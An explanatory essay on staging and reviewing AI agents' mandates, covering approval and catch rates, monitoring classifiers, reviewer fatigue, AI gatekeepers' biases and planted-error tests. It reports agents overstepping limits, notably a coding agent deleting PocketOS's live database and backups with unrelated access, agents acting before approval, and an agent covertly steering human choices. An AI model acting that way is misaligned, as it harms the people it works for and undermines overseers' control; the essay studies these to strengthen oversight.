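AI developers have some experience with stopping and restarting, but mostly with whole models rather than single mandates. In July 2026, OpenAI paused a model designed for long-running work and later restored it on a limited basis. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has also called for developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before continuing a frontier training run.

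These decisions suggest that a developer will sometimes stop a model in which it has invested heavily. Outsiders can't calculate what share of unsafe models the reviews catch, because they don't know how many passed.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, loosened one of its own gates in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor. There could be good reasons for the change, since one company's pause may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But it illustrates the weakness of self-chosen stopping rules, which the company that sets them can also drop.

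Anthropic has also widened the authority of its coding agent, Claude Code, in steps. The agent used to ask its user before running most commands. In a newer setting called auto mode, a classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky) makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company tested auto mode, then made it the default for individual and team subscriptions in August. Large organisations still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps for the same subscriptions.

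Before the August change took effect, though, Anthropic said it planned to extend the default to large organisations within about a month. That left little time for the first group's experience to influence the decision, so the plan was more like a schedule than a stage gate.

Auto mode also has a rule for taking authority away. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A principal could use a similar rule on a longer mandate, so that an agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its limits loses some freedom before the next gate.

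### Human decisions at AI companies

As agents do more of the work inside AI companies, the remaining human decisions become more important. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety company, studied how far developers have delegated their own research to agents (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

According to their report, agents wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase by November 2026. Agents also do most of the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and its staff read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

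Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to put pressure on those decisions too. Once agents do nearly everything else, the slowest step is waiting for a person. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that wants to move faster has a clear reason to remove its remaining gates.

It could also keep the gates but approve whatever the agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. It is hard to know how worrying this is without knowing how often people would have chosen it anyway. But an agent that writes the proposal, selects the evidence and recommends a decision has a lot of influence over the person who approves it.

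Stopping an agent can take hours even when a reviewer responds quickly. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. A large incident could take much longer to review. Reading 5,000 flagged records at 50 a week would take 100 weeks, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

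Pistillo and colleagues want developers to publish a list of decisions that only people may make, such as approving large training runs or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it was considering human approval for certain decisions but didn't specify which.

A list wouldn't show whether people exercise any judgment, so Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to airport X-ray screens. These tests may make reviewers look better than they are, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test. The test should include some sound proposals too.

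### How often users approve an agent's requests

Approval rates are much easier to collect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. As with company gates, the refusal rate doesn't show what share of the dangerous requests users catch. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the user refuses 30, those 30 could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

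The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have arranged not to see, as they may do when they find a gate annoying. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

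To measure directly how often dangerous commands are caught, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Combining the testers with the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the same happens at larger gates, a principal who adds more reviews to a mandate may end up with less careful reviews.

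The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, so they may have been less careful than real users, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic designed the study and used it to support its own product. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

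Users seem to examine larger decisions more closely. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single requests. A plan is more like the material at a gate, since it describes the next piece of work and lets the user judge whether it is worth doing. But users lose almost nothing by rejecting a plan, because the agent can write another in a minute. Many of these rejections are probably requests for changes, which Cooper would call "recycle" rather than "kill". Rejecting a plan before the work begins is also easier than ending a project after two months of spending.

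No published study seems to have measured the catch rate of a staged mandate for an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues also found no published test of the people who review agents' activity inside AI companies. The closest available figure, 13.6%, comes from people deciding on single commands in a test environment. If a gatekeeper did no better with the riskier version of the $10 million project, the project would lose about $2.1 million on average. A gatekeeper who reads a full report once a month might do far better, but nobody has shown this.

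## Allowing for the ways AI agents differ from teams and founders

Until someone measures this, a principal has to rely on evidence about product teams and start-ups. That evidence helps only where an agent resembles a team or a founder, and agents differ from both in several respects.

### Harm beyond the budget

An investor who pays a $2 million tranche can normally lose no more than that $2 million before the next decision. The company might do far more damage, but the law usually limits a shareholder's loss to what it has invested. An AI agent, by contrast, tends to work inside the principal's systems with the principal's passwords, so the principal bears the damage.

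In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using access to the company's cloud host that was unrelated to the task. The volume held both the live database and the latest backups, and deleting it took nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental firms then couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

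The task probably cost a few dollars, so a spending cap would not have helped. The safety rules PocketOS had given the agent didn't help either. Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. As TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains, one command could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent get from the test environment into the live one. Crane had an interest in blaming his suppliers, but if his account is right, the size of the loss depended on what the agent could access, not on its budget.

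A spending cap therefore limits a principal's possible losses only if the principal also limits the agent's permissions. Suppose the charity gives its newsletter agent $500 for a stage and lets it email all 40,000 subscribers. If one offensive issue makes 5% of them unsubscribe, and each would have donated $10 a year, the charity loses $20,000 a year, or forty times the stage's budget. If the agent can email only the 200 trial subscribers, the same mistake costs $100 a year.

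This kind of damage happens before the gate, where even an excellent reviewer can't prevent it, so in this respect gates protect a principal less well than they protect an investor. With a catch rate of 80%, the riskier version of the $10 million project was worth $2.06 million. If its first stage also has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of damage, that costs $2.5 million on average, and the project now loses an average of $0.44 million.

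### More work between reviews

Agents can also work much faster than teams. A monthly gate for a product team covers what a few people did in about twenty working days, while an agent could take thousands of actions in the same month. The length of a stage is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent could do in it, and a principal might do better to end a stage after a set amount of spending or number of emails.

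The evidence often arrives no faster, though. The charity needs a month to find out whether people read the newsletter. A part-time editor sending weekly issues would send about four in that time, but an agent sending daily issues would send 30. If subscribers didn't want the newsletter, the agent would have annoyed them many more times before the charity found out.

An agent's speed makes gates work better when the agent can produce the evidence itself. If a software team needs three months to build a prototype and an agent needs three days, the principal can test the idea and drop it before the team would have finished planning. Speed helps with questions that a test on a computer can settle, but it does harm when the answer depends on how people behave over time.

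### Stopping without ending a career

Stopping a weak project should be easier when an agent is doing the work. Unlike the managers in Guedj and Scharfstein's model, an agent has no job to lose, and the principal doesn't have to find it other work or face awkward encounters with it afterwards.

The people around the agent still have careers to protect. The head of fundraising may have proposed the newsletter agent, and the director may have told the trustees that sign-ups had tripled. Because they chose the goal, the experiments on escalation suggest that they will keep believing in it for too long. Low costs could make this worse. If another month costs $500 and the project employs nobody, they may never think it worth meeting to decide whether to continue.

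Agents also stop on their own, sometimes for bad reasons. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested whether agents could navigate a large collection of software tools to complete tasks. In one analysis of failed runs, GPT-5.4 had explicitly given up in 77.3%, although it had been told that every task was solvable. Gemini-3.5-Flash instead kept going until it had exhausted its search in 90.8% of its failures.

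A gatekeeper who is told that a goal is impossible should ask which model tried. GPT-5.4 often stopped once its current approach no longer looked useful, without trying another. The gatekeeper can easily check the claim by giving the same task to a different model, which is much harder to do with founders.

### Nothing to gain or lose

A founder's shares give her a reason to exaggerate her results, but also a reason to look after the company. An agent has neither shares nor a salary. Its training and instructions presumably shape how carefully it works, and its developer wants to keep customers, but it is unclear how well any of this replaces a personal stake.

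Some simulations suggest that an agent can neglect its work in ways that a founder probably wouldn't. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated company's finances and describes two of the failures. GPT-5.4 analyzed the company's position at the start, never updated its analysis and ran out of cash. Qwen3.5-397B forecast repeatedly but put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. A founder whose own shares were about to become worthless would probably have looked at the accounts again, though real founders run out of money too, and these are two selected cases.

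*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, shows why a good report can hide an agent's failure to act on what it has worked out. GPT-5.4 identified sudden rises in freight prices in its reasoning, yet in 87% of the runs with such a rise it never locked in a rate. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out that a port was congested. It later ordered nothing, although it had had no stock for two weeks, because it counted 104 units in transit as incoming supply, when many of them were stuck behind the same port.

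Gatekeepers tend to trust a team that can describe its own problems accurately. With an agent, the gatekeeper should also check what the agent did about the problems it describes. Agents have no personal incentives, which removes one reason to mislead the gatekeeper but leaves the gatekeeper with more problems to catch.

### Reruns, logs and copies

Agents' clearest advantage is the evidence they can provide. A principal can run an agent ten times from the same starting point to see whether a bad result was just bad luck, which an investor can't do with a company. The principal can also log every action and try a copy on test data before giving the agent access to anything real. This should make gates work better, provided the reviewer knows what such evidence can show.

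Agreement among ten runs of an agent is weaker evidence than it seems. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) points out that a confidently wrong agent can repeat its answer as consistently as a correct one. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of missing a workable plan. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If the agent misses it because of a blind spot that every run shares, the chance is still 30%. Using several different models helps only if they have different blind spots.

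Logs can also mislead reviewers. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test run in which a model rejected one of the software's settings, so every task failed after a single call to the model. The software hid the error, and the run finished with a plausible-looking log. A reviewer who only skimmed the log could have concluded that the tasks were too hard. The paper recommends checking that each task used at least a minimum number of calls.

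Few gatekeepers will read an agent's logs, and the agent's own account may not be much use to them. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) counted 258 of 480 replies from eight current models as unusable to the person who had asked for the work. The share ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. In six of the eight models, replies after three or more turns of work were unusable more often than replies that needed no tools, which is a bad sign for reports on a month of work. However, the models had no instructions about how to write their replies, so a principal who specifies the report in advance may get a better one.

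### AI models as gatekeepers

With so much material to check, a principal may want another AI model to review it. A model can read far more of the record than a person can, and it has no career to protect. But models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the human tendency to keep funding a failing project because of the money already spent on it.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini model several versions of Staw's investment experiment in 6,500 trials.

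| Role of the model | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 2,000 | After bad results, gave its own earlier choice $4.65 million of $20 million on average |
| Advising an executive | 2,000 | Never backed an executive's plan to reinvest after bad results |
| Pair in which one decides and the other advises | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Pair of equals | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
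| Playing an executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | Gave the failing division 68.95% of $50 million on average |

When it decided alone, o4-mini did the opposite of Staw's students. It cut funding after bad results, and it gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had inherited, which received $5.18 million. After good results, it gave the division about $14 million in either case.

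As an adviser, it turned down all 500 plans to reinvest in a division that had done badly, but it also withheld support from 94.4% of the plans to reinvest in a division that had recovered. With a gatekeeper that had those rates, the riskier version of the $10 million project would lose about $0.7 million on average, because the funder would keep paying for first stages and almost never finish a good project.

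The results for pairs are more worrying, because a second reviewer is supposed to help. The two models exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, and as equals they escalated in all but two trials. The discussion may have caused this, but some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share for one division as 46.2% in the first kind of pair, 99.2% in the second and 48.7% overall. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%. The group averages also match the escalation rates exactly, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The escalation rates could still be right, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

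In the last version, Barkett and colleagues prompted the model to play an executive who had championed the failing division for more than two decades and whose stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college. A model that favours the division under these instructions may just be playing the part well. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split instead of running the same case without the pressures, so it is hard to tell how much the pressures added. It would still be sensible not to give an AI gatekeeper a character with a stake in the project.

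### Tests on newer models

All of those trials used one model from April 2025. Later studies cover more models, but their findings differ on how strongly past investment affects the models, partly because the studies measure different things.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in any version of its test on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Bose also gives a reason to be careful with copies of famous experiments. Under the ordinary prompt, the model never went along with scripted companions who gave a wrong answer to an easy question, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the classic conformity experiment. Barkett and colleagues followed Staw's case closely, so o4-mini may have recognised it. But recognition would be more likely to push a model towards Staw's result than away from it, and o4-mini went the other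 way when it decided alone.

Other models do seem to persist. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game designed to study why people cling to goals they should abandon. GPT-5 persisted more than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much.

Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the best test on recent models in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They asked models to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before a model started, they filled its history with ten steps of work, which either followed a dead end or covered neutral material of similar length. They checked whether the model switched to a productive line of search.

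Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end. Claude Opus 5's switching rate fell by 15 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 5, both from close to 100%. Qwen3-Next's fell from 87% to 23.5%. Describing the earlier work in the notes as the model's own, rather than a previous assistant's, made no detectable difference.

Replacing the decision maker was among the better remedies for people, but that last result suggests that a fresh agent may get stuck in the same place if it reads the old agent's notes. A reviewer could form a first opinion from the goal and the results before reading the history. Nobody has tested this order on funding decisions, though, and deciding whether a project deserves another $9 million is very different from searching for a fact.

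### Setting up an AI reviewer

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they had produced it than in a new one. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect. An agent should therefore not review its own stage in the same session, and if the reviewer is a second copy of the same model, it should start with a new conversation.

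Warning the reviewer about bias may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on three older models, using management cases from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The warnings slightly worsened a group of biases that includes sunk cost. In a separate test, reversing the order of two options changed the models' choice in 30% to 66% of cases. A principal could ask for each decision twice, once with "continue" first and once with "stop" first, and send the decision to a person if the answers differ.

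Adding more AI reviewers may achieve little. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 leading models on questions that nobody could have answered in advance, so the right response was to decline. When given the most background data, the models answered anyway 42.5% of the time. In the paper's main test, such answers were less accurate than saying "50%" every time, yet the models agreed with each other in 90% of cases. Similarly, three AI reviewers given extensive evidence about an uncertain project could all confidently approve it, and their approvals would be worth little more than one.

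A model that divides a budget among several agents might also stick with an early favourite. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents should get a task in each of 50 consecutive rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they had picked the worse agent.

An AI gatekeeper could pass doubtful cases to a person, but models differ widely in when they do this. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that a model's size and design did not predict its threshold for doing so. Models made close to the best possible decisions when they were given more time to reason and told how bad each kind of mistake would be. The tests used simple predictions with two possible outcomes, so a principal should still try a model on past gate decisions, including decisions about good projects, before relying on it.

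### An AI chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

Field evidence of one agent supervising another's spending is scarce, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one case, a small shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the company's offices. Claudius gave too many discounts and free items, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

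Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Much of the generosity seems to have shifted to forms that the original complaint didn't mention.

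The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite its chief executive, Cash. By then Claudius also had newer models and better tools, and employees had grown tired of pressing it for deals, so the figures don't show how much Cash contributed. The agents ran on versions of Claude from 2025, and current models may do better.

Anthropic attributes this to both agents using the same underlying model, which gave them many of the same weaknesses. It also suspects that their training to be helpful made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. That tendency is a weakness in a gatekeeper, who must sometimes turn people down.

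Anthropic got better results from a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. This led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. A person still had to approve purchases because Claudius had no access to a payment system.

The two agents could both review a proposal and miss the same problem. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, Cash called the idea brilliant and both agents were ready to go ahead. Cash cancelled the deal only after another employee mentioned that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

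## Drafting a staged mandate and testing its reviews

The onion contract fell through because an employee raised a point that neither agent had checked. A principal can't count on that kind of luck, so it should decide beforehand what to check at each review and what the agent may do until then.

In this invented example, a firm that makes booking software for dentists spends $100,000 a month on rented servers and storage. Its finance director asks an AI agent to cut this bill to $70,000 within six months. The bill includes storage for the firm's backups, so deleting them would count as progress toward the goal.

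### A mandate in three stages

| | Stage 1: read-only analysis | Stage 2: changes on a copy | Stage 3: limited live changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | $2,000 or 3 weeks, whichever runs out first | $8,000 or 7 weeks | $5,000 or 16 weeks |
| **Permissions** | Read bills and usage records; change nothing | Change anything in a separate copy with made-up patient records; no live passwords | Make only the changes on the approved list, starting with 5% of the system for a week |
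| **Evidence due** | A list of possible savings; an engineer checks it against the cloud provider's bills | Speed and errors when the copy handles a recorded week of customer traffic | The provider's monthly bills, and a record of outages and complaints |
| **Stopping rule** | End the mandate if the savings come to less than $10,000 a month | End it if the copy makes more errors than the live system, or if the savings fall below $10,000 | Suspend the agent if errors double or it tries anything not on the list; end the mandate if the bill hasn't fallen by $10,000 after two months |

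The operations director decides at the end of each stage whether the work continues. The agent's passwords expire on the same day, so the work stops if nobody makes a decision.

### The evidence for each choice

The read-only stage comes first because it is cheap and could change the decision, in line with the arithmetic on the $10 million project. This argument holds only if three weeks of reading bills will show which savings are real.

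The copy in stage 2 has its own passwords because of accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent got from a test environment into the live database. *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) reports that the outage lasted around 30 hours. PocketOS rebuilt records from payment histories and email confirmations and recovered a months-old backup, but it permanently lost more recent data. This is one accident, and most of the details come from the company's founder, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but separate passwords take little effort to set up.

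*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that software should enforce an agent's permissions. It describes QuantHarness, a system in which an agent develops trading strategies in stages and software limits the agent's tools at each stage. In 30 test tasks, the agent could avoid a delay by preparing data before it had approval, and it tried to do so in 22. The software blocked all 22 attempts when the limits were on, and all 22 succeeded when the limits were off.

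Mao and colleagues also tested 14 runs in which they replaced the strategy after an AI reviewer had approved it. A check that the final version matched the approved one caught all 14 replacements, and without the check all 14 went through. The firm needs a similar check in stage 3, so that the agent can't act on a later list than the one the director approved. The results are partly by design, because software that compares two files detects any difference between them. They also come from one model working in the researchers' own system.

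The evidence for writing the stopping rules in advance is moderate. A predetermined rule was one of the two best remedies in the experiment with senior executives, but they were judging a single failed launch, and a near miss can make people more willing to continue. Arora and colleagues also advise teams to set thresholds beforehand, so that nobody can explain away a poor result later. They point out that "keep trying" is itself a decision about what an agent should do, and that leaving it unstated often leads to runaway behaviour. Their advice is plausible but untested. The mandate here follows it by giving each stage a date and a spending limit.

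The operations director is the gatekeeper because the finance director asked for the cut and may be slow to give up on it. In experiments and a study of bank loans, changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access and reverse its changes. The report offers no experimental evidence for this, but without that authority the operations director could only give advice.

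An engineer checks the agent's list against the provider's bills because the agent's own report may not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Better presentation may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The tasks involved answering questions, so this is only indirect evidence about a six-month mandate.

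The firm holds three reviews instead of approving every change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. The second reviewer is likely to be approving requests automatically by the three-hundredth. In the tests of Claude Code, people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which supports this concern but doesn't show that three is the right number of reviews.

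### Two reviews of the same plan

After three weeks, the agent submits a plan with three proposals:

| Proposal | Monthly saving | Effect on normal service |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off test servers at night and on weekends | $8,000 | None |
| Move the booking system to smaller servers | $6,000 | None |
| Keep backups for a week instead of a year, and delete the second copy in another city | $16,000 | None |

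Suppose the operations director checks only the savings. They add up to $30,000 a month, which meets the finance director's target exactly and is well above the $10,000 minimum. The engineer confirms the figures. The agent has spent only $1,600 of its $2,000, so the operations director approves stage 2.

The next review also misses the problem. The copy handles a recorded week of traffic perfectly because ordinary bookings never use a backup. In stage 3, the agent deletes the old backups, the bill falls to $70,000 and the finance director is delighted. Two months later, an engineer discovers that a faulty update has been corrupting patient records for three weeks. The oldest backup is seven days old, so every backup the firm has contains corrupted records.

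The agent told the truth throughout and stayed within its permissions. Each review found what the mandate told it to look for.

Suppose the director also asks whether the firm would be better off if the agent did exactly what it proposes. For each saving, the director asks what the firm was getting for its money. The test servers did nothing at night, and the booking system had more capacity than it needed. But the old backups let the firm recover from mistakes that nobody notices for weeks, and the second copy protects it against a fire.

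The backups cost $192,000 a year. If losing the records would cost the firm $6 million, deleting the backups makes sense only if the chance of needing them in a given year is below 3.2%. The firm's engineers estimate that chance at 5%, so deleting the backups would lose the firm an average of $108,000 a year.

If the director removed only the third proposal and let the rest continue, the agent would still have a target of $70,000 and would have to find another $16,000 elsewhere, perhaps by deleting security records. The director therefore ends the mandate and revokes the agent's access. The firm can start a new mandate with a better goal, such as cutting the bill as far as possible while still being able to restore any record from the past year within four hours, even after losing a data centre.

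The new mandate needs different evidence too. In stage 2, an engineer should delete the copy's database and try to restore it from the backups. If that takes more than four hours, the plan fails, however much money it saves. QuantHarness has a similar rule that good financial results can't make up for a failed check. In stage 3, the agent's passwords shouldn't allow it to change or delete backups. The two remaining proposals would save $14,000 a month, which is still above the minimum.

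The case for asking about the goal rests mainly on logic and on Cooper's experience with value criteria. No experiment seems to have tested whether asking it makes reviewers stop more harmful plans by agents. A director who didn't know what backups were for might ask about the goal and still approve the plan.

### What a run of approvals reveals

If the firm gives agents many such mandates, it will build up a record of review decisions. If its reviewers have approved the last 20 stages, the agents may be doing good work, or the reviewers may be approving stages regardless of quality.

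To judge which is more likely, the firm has to assume how often stages fail. Suppose 20% of the stages that reach a review are failing, and the reviewers never stop a good one. They approve all of the good 80%, plus whatever share of the failing 20% they miss. If *k* is the catch rate, the chance that they approve any one stage is:

chance of approval = 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *k*)

With a catch rate of 80%, the chance of each approval is 0.84, so the chance of 20 in a row is 0.84^20, or about 3%. With a catch rate of 10%, the chance of each approval rises to 0.98, and the chance of 20 in a row to about 67%.

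The weak gate is therefore about 22 times as likely to produce this record. If the firm initially thought the two gates were equally likely, it should now be about 96% sure that it has the weak one.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed share of failing stages:

| Share of stages that are failing | Chance of 20 approvals in a row, 80% catch rate | Chance of 20 approvals in a row, 10% catch rate |
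|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 90% |
| 20% | 3% | 67% |
| 50% | less than 0.01% | 36% |

If only 5% of stages are failing, even good reviewers will often approve 20 in a row, so that record is weak evidence of their skill. The firm can't estimate the share of stages that are failing from the number of refusals, because weak reviewers refuse few stages however many are failing. It could instead pick some old reports at random and have someone examine them thoroughly. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the results with what reviewers caught under their normal workload. That would give the firm a rough catch rate as well as an estimate of the share of stages that are failing.

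The formula also holds only if the 20 decisions are independent. If they all concern the same mandate and its goal is wrong, one mistake could produce all 20 approvals. A single mandate, such as the cloud-bill one, also has too few reviews to reliably distinguish a good gate from a poor one. All three stages would pass 59% of the time with an 80% catch rate and 94% of the time with a 10% catch rate.

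### Planting failing reports

A firm can test its reviewers more directly by planting reports that should fail review, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies. Reid and colleagues recommend the same test. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs testing.

For the cloud bill, one planted report might count the same saving twice. Another might count as savings $12,000 of costs that were moved to a different department's account, and a third might rely on a test of the smaller servers run only on a quiet Sunday. Someone who knows which reports are fake has to intercept any approval of them before an agent can act on it.

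Suppose the firm plants 10 failing reports and the reviewers approve all of them. The true catch rate need not be zero, because decent reviewers can have a bad run. If the catch rate is *k*, the chance of missing all 10 is (1 − *k*) multiplied by itself 10 times. The 95% upper bound is the catch rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

A review with a catch rate above about 26% would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all 10. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. The formula is more useful here because even 26% is far below the 47% that the riskier version of the $10 million project needed to break even.

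Ten reports are less useful for showing that a gate is good. If the reviewers catch 8, the 95% lower bound on their catch rate is only about 49%. If they catch all 10, the bound is 74%. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 80%, the firm would need them to catch 14 out of 14.

Other fields have used planted errors, with very different results. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a medical journal sent 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors added to each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on*, which covers the same study, gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three papers. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the images of weapons and bombs that software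 had added to X-rays of luggage.

The airport screeners know roughly what they are looking for and get frequent feedback. At many airports, those who miss too many of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Reviewers of an agent's report are more like the journal's reviewers because they could face almost any kind of flaw. But the journal study doesn't show how often reviewers catch bad papers, since a reviewer who finds only three of nine errors may still reject the paper. A firm should put just one serious flaw in each planted report, so that reviewers would stop the project if, and only if, they found it.

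The closest test with AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), is smaller. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, so people had to find the fault themselves. They found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Planting errors is therefore a better way to test reviewers than asking them whether they are sure.

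People did better once they had seen their results. They corrected 10 of 36 faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, although practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. The extra care may also wear off quickly. After an obvious failure, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a firm should plant faulty reports regularly and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed.

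The planted reports also have to look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate the airport's images, 34% of the images seemed unrealistic in some way, such as showing a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The safest method is probably to take a real report and change one thing in it.

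The test shouldn't include too many fakes either. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people detect a smaller share of targets when they are rare, for example in 2% of images instead of 50%. If half of the reports in a test are bad, the test will probably overstate the share of bad reports that reviewers catch in ordinary use. People also raise more false alarms when targets are common, so the firm should count how many sound reports its reviewers stop.

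### Signs that a gate no longer decides

Some problems are visible without a test, most simply when nobody can remember the last refusal. The firm should work out how likely its run of approvals would be if a realistic share of reports were failing, then plant some failing reports. If the reviewers catch them, the agents may just be doing good work. If they don't, the firm should change the reviewers or give them fewer reports. Reid and colleagues suggest capping reviewers' workload and tracking how long they spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent. The firm should not set a quota for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by stopping good projects.

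Another sign is that review meetings end without a decision, as they did in about half of the businesses that Cooper and Edgett surveyed. The remedy is to let the agent's budget and passwords expire on the day of the meeting. Cooper also describes a "hollow Go", a decision to proceed when nobody is available to carry it out. If the engineer who would watch the live changes is on leave for a month, stage 3 should wait.

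It is also a bad sign when reviewers change the criteria after seeing the results. Suppose the agent finds safe savings of $9,200 a month, and someone says that $10,000 was always a rough figure. That may be true, but it would have been more convincing before the result came in. The firm should keep a dated copy of the original criteria and show it at the review.

New information can still justify different criteria, as it did when the operations director realised what the backups were for. A sensible rule lets a reviewer stop the work at once for a new reason, but allows work that has missed its old criteria to continue only under a new mandate. Someone who didn't write the old mandate should approve the new one.

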